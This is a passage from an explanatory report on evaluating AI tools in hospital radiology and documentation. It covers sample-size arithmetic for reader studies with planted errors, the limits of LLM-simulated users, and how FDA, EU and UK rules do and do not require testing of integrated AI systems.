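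The FDA recommends fixing the study plan and analysis in advance. Here the main outcome would be missed overrides. With five outcomes, two displays and two kinds of error, a team that chose its main outcome after the study could probably find a result that favoured its preferred display.

### How precise the answer would be

Each display produces 200 decisions on planted errors, from 20 readers with ten errors each. These decisions aren't fully independent, because a sceptical reader will reject most of the errors and a trusting one will accept most. The within-reader correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing how a reader handled one error reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if each reader always does the same thing. For n readers with m errors each and a correlation of ρ,

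effective observations = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, this gives 200 / 1.9, so the 200 decisions contain as much information as about 105 independent ones. If readers reject half the errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

| Readers | Planted errors each | Effective observations | Margin of error |
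|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 69 | ±12 points |
| 20 | 10 | 105 | ±10 points |
| 20 | 20 | 138 | ±8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | ±8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 211 | ±7 points |

Recruiting more readers helps more than showing each reader more errors. Forty readers shown five errors each provide slightly more information than 20 readers shown 20 each, from half as many decisions. Twenty readers could not provide more than 200 effective observations, however many errors they were shown.

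A comparison between the two displays is less precise because both rates are uncertain, and the margin of error for the difference is about 14 points. If the probability display raised the share of rejected errors from 50% to 60%, this study would usually fail to detect the improvement. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 73 readers per display. The hospital group could instead show every reader both displays, with different errors for each. That would cut the margin to about 9 points with 20 readers, but readers who had learned to be suspicious with one display might stay suspicious with the other.

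The formula also ignores the correlation between decisions about the same film. If that correlation were also 0.1 and all 20 readers saw the same ten errors, the margin for a single display would grow from 10 to about 14 points. The study therefore draws its errors from a pool of 40, which reduces the margin to about 10.5 points.

This kind of similarity made a large difference in the trainees' mammography study. The trainees changed 216 ratings, making 125 (57.9%) more suspicious and 91 less suspicious. If those changes were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points, and upgrades would clearly be in the majority. Allowing for repeated ratings by the same trainees and of the same breasts widened the interval to between 39.7% and 74.1%, about as wide as 30 independent changes would have given.

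### What weakens these studies

In the X-ray study, the AI is wrong on 10% of films, which is probably a higher error rate than readers would accept in a hospital. They may become suspicious and reject more wrong results than they would in real use. They may also be more alert because a quarter of the films show cancer. With a realistic error rate of 1%, however, each reader would need 1,000 films to see ten errors. At 90 seconds per film, reading them twice would take 50 hours instead of 5.

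If an AI component makes errors in only 1% of cases, a study at that rate needs many cases to include enough errors. A smaller study can show some readers output with a 5% error rate and others output with a 20% error rate. If both groups reject about the same share of errors, that share may also hold at 1%. If the 5% group rejects a smaller share, readers would probably reject an even smaller share at 1%.

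Participants also know they are in a test, so some will look harder than usual, and others will take less care because no patient can be hurt. If people spend twice as long on each film as they do at work, the study probably underestimates missed overrides. Researchers should tell participants that some results may be wrong, but needn't say how many or that missed overrides are the main outcome.

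With the staff's consent, a hospital could make the test more realistic by adding old films with planted errors to the ordinary worklist. The software would have to keep reports on these films out of patients' records and reveal each error as soon as the reader finished. The films would also take time away from real patients, so only a few would be acceptable.

The trainees' study has a different weakness. The ten trainees rated 223 breasts without AI and then, at least four weeks later, rated them again with the AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, but nobody did a second reading without AI, so we can't tell how many of those changes the AI caused. If the trainees would have changed 8% of their ratings anyway, the AI had little effect.

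The direction of the changes is some evidence that the AI influenced the ratings. When the AI reported no findings, 67 of the 79 changes made the rating less suspicious. When it reported high suspicion, 63 of 66 made the rating more suspicious. A second look could still explain part of this pattern, because the breasts the AI flagged as highly suspicious were presumably more likely to contain something the trainees had underrated.

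The screen also displayed each trainee's first rating during the second reading. As noted in the study, this may have reduced the number of changes, because people like to be consistent. The two weaknesses bias the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell which had the larger effect.

The same problem affects the study's most encouraging result. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious in the first reading and 82.3% in the second. The published figures imply that this improvement comes from only 30 breasts. Overall, 131 changes moved towards the experts' rating and 80 moved away from it. The study also had no planted errors, so it can't show how often trainees would reject a wrong result.

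The control group in the X-ray study prevents this problem. It adds 20 readers and 100 hours of reading, a third of the total, which may be why researchers leave such groups out.

### Can user studies keep up with new models?

A company may release a new version of its model every few months, while a good user study can easily take a year. Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. If a hospital installs each update as it arrives, the results may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Updating the model during the study can make the results hard to interpret, so the DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about whether to allow it.

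However, much of what a user study measures depends on people and screens, which change more slowly than models. Suppose readers reject half of the tool's errors, and an update reduces the errors from 20 to 10 per 1,000 films. If readers still reject half, the number that get through falls from 10 to 5, and testers only need to measure the new error rate, which doesn't require users. But if the remaining errors are more convincing and readers reject only 20% of them, 8 get through, a reduction of 2 instead of the expected 5.

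A standing test panel can check whether readers reject fewer of the AI's errors after an update. The hospital group keeps 20 readers on call, and after each important update they spend an afternoon reading films that include ten of the new version's errors. If the share of errors they reject fell from 50% to 30%, the session would probably detect it, but it would probably miss a fall to 45%. Panel members will get better at spotting planted errors with practice, so the hospital group should replace some members each time.

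Retesting only the cases that changed saves more work. If the displayed result changes on only 60 of 2,000 films when the stored cases are automatically rerun, readers need to look at only those 60. This works as long as the screen stays the same and people trust the tool about as much as before. A new layout requires another usability test even if the model hasn't changed.

A more ambitious idea is to replace the readers with simulated users, language models that play the part of a person using the tool. So far, they have been poor at predicting what people do, though they are cheap and can test a new version overnight.

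*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with 50 people from an earlier experiment. The people had seen the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chosen whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The most accurate simulated user's reliance rates differed from theirs by 22.5 percentage points on average. Wang and Hu estimated that a second group of 50 people would have differed from the first by about 2.5 points.

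The simulated user's errors were also largest when the AI sounded certain. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject, and the simulated user did so 7% to 15% of the time. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, but the simulated user did so only 33% to 53% of the time. A safety test with this simulated user would therefore have greatly underestimated how readily people accept a confident wrong answer.

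Simulated users also did badly at showing which of two conditions is riskier, a comparison that could be useful even when the predicted rates are wrong. The same simulated user was off by 8.3 points on average when it predicted how much reliance would differ between subjects such as mathematics and law. Assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only openly available models, none of them among the most capable, so better models might do better.

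A more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic simulated user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who asked an AI agent to do things such as change a flight. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, results and ratings matched those of real people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT family, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models built specially to imitate people scored 67.2 or less.

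The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This made the agent look more successful than it was with real people, which is a serious flaw in a safety test because the test depends on how users react to mistakes.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks, also concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), simulated participants gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A hospital that compared two displays with simulated users could easily choose one because of a difference that doesn't exist.

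The closest medical test is the one Bean and colleagues ran with simulated patients, mentioned earlier. In 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none, whereas real people's choices varied. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming the condition were unrelated.

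None of these studies simulated a radiologist reading a film, so a simulated reader might still work. But a hospital would first have to show that the simulation predicts when real readers will fail to override the AI's mistakes, which takes a user study. Until then, simulated users are better suited to finding broken buttons and missing messages, where it matters less whether they behave like people.

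The hospital can also delay an update and keep using the old version, as the LungIMPACT hospitals did throughout their trial. During the delay it may miss cancers that the new version would have found, but the panel could test most updates within a few weeks.

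## What regulators ask developers to test

Hospitals choose to run most of the tests described so far. Regulators mainly address the companies that make AI tools, and ask for different things depending on whether a tool counts as a medical device.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

A company usually has to send the FDA evidence that an AI-enabled medical device is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, cited earlier for its definition of a critical task, recommends what to include. It uses "model" only for the mathematical part that turns inputs into predictions and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. Several of its recommendations concern parts of the device other than the model.

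The company should describe the pre-processing and post-processing as well as the model. For the chest X-ray tool, that would include the brightness conversion and the threshold. If a product contains several models, the company should add a diagram of how their outputs combine. For a product like HistoMet, the diagram would show an FDA reviewer that the first model's false positives go on to the second.

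Test data should go through the same preparation as data in live use, including any filter for blurred images. For tools that assist people, the FDA also wants a usability evaluation and evidence of how well the person and the device perform together.

A company that followed this advice would find many of the faults described in earlier sections. But it would be testing its own product, usually before a particular hospital had connected it to other systems. The draft also leaves the legal standard for approval unchanged. In one common route, 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device doesn't need to contain AI, but among other conditions, both must have the same intended use and the new one must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

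The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. Taylor reports that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. Like the pulse-oximeter guidance, it will remain a set of recommendations after it is finalised.

### Which decision-support tools escape review

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

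1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a radiologist's written report.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

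The chest X-ray and mammography tools fail the first criterion, so they are devices.

The 2022 version of the guidance discussed automation bias and time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The FDA revised it in January 2026, and lawyers described the change differently. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) says the FDA removed the discussion, which expanded the ways professionals could use software without it becoming a device. Another Mondaq analysis says time-critical use became a factor under the fourth criterion, which gives companies more flexibility. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion but now considers time-critical use under both the third and the fourth.

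In the guidance, the FDA has moved its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. It now writes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so an urgent tool that used to fail the third is still a device because it now fails the fourth. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm.

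The first version of the revision, dated 6 January, caused part of the confusion because it still mentioned time-critical use under the third criterion. An analysis in the National Law Review suggested that this was probably an oversight. On 29 January the FDA issued a correction that deleted a leftover reference, presumably the same one.

The larger change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance gives pairs of examples:

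| Subject | The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Risk of future events, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, but for the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Choice of care for chronic pain | Choice of care after an injury |
| Lung transplant | Risk of death within 90 days or a year | Risk of death in hospital, based on near real-time measurements |
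| Radiology | Suggested diagnosis based on the radiologist's findings | Findings produced from the image itself |

The National Law Review analysis points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The FDA reviews software that reads a radiology image, but not necessarily the software that turns the written findings into a suggested diagnosis. It lists a summary of an image-reading program's output, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (CAD is computer-aided detection), among the medical information that unreviewed software may use. If the image-reading program marks a harmless vessel as a tumour and the mark reaches the diagnosis software, the FDA may have reviewed only the image-reading program.

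Some of the advice on the fourth criterion would still help. The FDA recommends telling users about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, so they would learn that the software had filled in a lactate result nobody had measured. It also says developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. But a company can decide for itself that its product meets the criteria, so the FDA may never see those tests.

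The criterion also relies on people checking recommendations when they can, but the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions gives reason to doubt that they will.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices such as chatbots that give medical advice. The paper says that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The public can comment until 19 October.

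According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper would rank devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool for patients may need stricter controls than one for doctors, because patients are less able to recognise an error. The chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues supports this concern.

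The paper also suggests judging a device by its competence at a task. A company might compare it with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. Digital Health Insights quotes a passage suggesting that the right comparison could depend on whether the device works alone or as part of a human-AI team. The trial of GPT-4 with doctors showed that this distinction is important.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. Some concern agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own. Others concern master files, which let the maker of a general-purpose model give the FDA confidential information that device companies can refer to. Such a file could help when a hospital product depends on another company's model, but it would describe only the model, so the device company would still have to test what its own product does with the output.

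### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and AI for uses the Act lists, such as prioritising emergency patients.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. This comes close to a duty to test the connections between components, but the Act doesn't prescribe an integration test. For systems that keep learning after sale, companies must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

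Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It names automation bias and requires companies to enable these people to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak standard, since planted errors misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI.

Companies must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. One of these measures could be the share of wrong outputs that users reject, but the Act doesn't require it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training, monitor the system, and make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

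Most of these duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, AI in medical devices must still meet the EU's existing device rules.

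### Why many AI scribes are not medical devices

American law also excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software falls under this exclusion. A scribe that only drafts notes can therefore avoid device review, regardless of its error rate. Covington adds that the FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. A scribe that diagnosed bronchitis from the sound of a cough would be a device, because the FDA lists that function among its examples of device functions.

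The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) drew a more detailed line in July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes nine examples, which reduce to a few types:

| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
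| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the record | No |
| Only summarises, but advertising claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Orders tests without asking a clinician | Yes |

Whether a product is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so two identical products can have different legal status if they are advertised differently. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help if the sales material implies otherwise. But if an AI scribe invents a diagnosis by mistake, that error alone doesn't make the scribe a medical device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that keep to their stated purpose, and to treat warnings as the weakest way of reducing risk.

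In England, AI scribes that are not medical devices must still meet the safety requirements that apply to every digital product in the NHS, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The supplier has to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. The hospital or practice has to prepare its own, along with a list of hazards and a monitoring plan. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The hospital or practice should also audit notes and collect its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

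*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards to consider automation bias and to secure contractual rights to check performance, including when the AI model changes.

These requirements provide some England-wide oversight of scribes, although Stanciuc, who reports that 27 are in use in England, says there is none. Much of the system still relies on organisations checking themselves. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's national list, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. In its guidance, NHS England sets no maximum error rate and doesn't ask anyone to plant errors in draft notes to see whether doctors catch them.

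### Should the rules be lighter?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that regulation delays useful tools. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). In Britain, the technology industry group techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). If scribes save doctors close to an hour a day, doctors lose that time when the tools are delayed. A full review of every update could also leave doctors using an older, less accurate version.

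Device status also doesn't guarantee independent testing. Suppliers on the NHS list previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class in the UK. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body. Dropping the Class I requirement therefore removed little independent testing.

Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, the UK regulator. These duties don't apply to an AI scribe that is not a medical device, so the MHRA may not learn that several hospitals have found the same error.

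The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that AI scribes do more than record, because they select what is important enough to include, and that selection can influence treatment. It warns that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on doctors and hospitals, and that a serious failure could lead to stricter rules later. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related objection that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

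The college also fears a collection of tools that cannot work together. This argument seems weaker, because NHS England tells hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the patient record, whatever the scribes' legal status.

The college's first argument is the strongest. The harm from a scribe's error depends on what happens to the note afterwards, not on the purpose that determines the scribe's legal status. An invented aspirin allergy can affect treatment just as much if the scribe was sold as an administrative tool. Instead of giving every scribe a full device review, regulators could require all scribes to process the same set of difficult recordings and publish the error rates, as long as the same reviewers applied the same rule to each product.

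More evidence may come from England's health safety investigator, which has opened an investigation into scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

### Links that nobody has to test together

The rules and guidance described here touch most links in the chain, but none of them clearly requires anyone to run test cases through these combinations as a hospital actually uses them:

| Combination | What current rules or guidance cover | What nobody has to test |
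|---|---|---|
| Scanner and model | Each manufacturer's own product | Whether the model still works after a scanner update at one hospital |
| Model and local alert rules | The settings the company submits for review | The hospital's own threshold, muting and delivery of alerts |
| Model and worklist | The company's product | Whether a lost result looks like a negative one |
| Two companies' AI tools | Each tool separately, or only one of them | Whether the second tool repeats or enlarges the first tool's errors |
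| Display and local staff | User studies by the company before sale | How often the hospital's own staff reject wrong results, especially after an update |
| Scribe and reviewing doctor | The doctor's responsibility to review | How many errors the review catches |
| Signed note and later users | In the EU, feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning | How far an error spreads into letters, bills, new notes and training data |

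England comes closest to covering these combinations, because each NHS organisation has to assess a product's hazards in its own setting. A hospital could list a lost X-ray result as a hazard and rely on staff noticing the loss as the safeguard. NHS England's guidance does not explicitly require the hospital to test that safeguard by disconnecting the server and checking whether staff notice.
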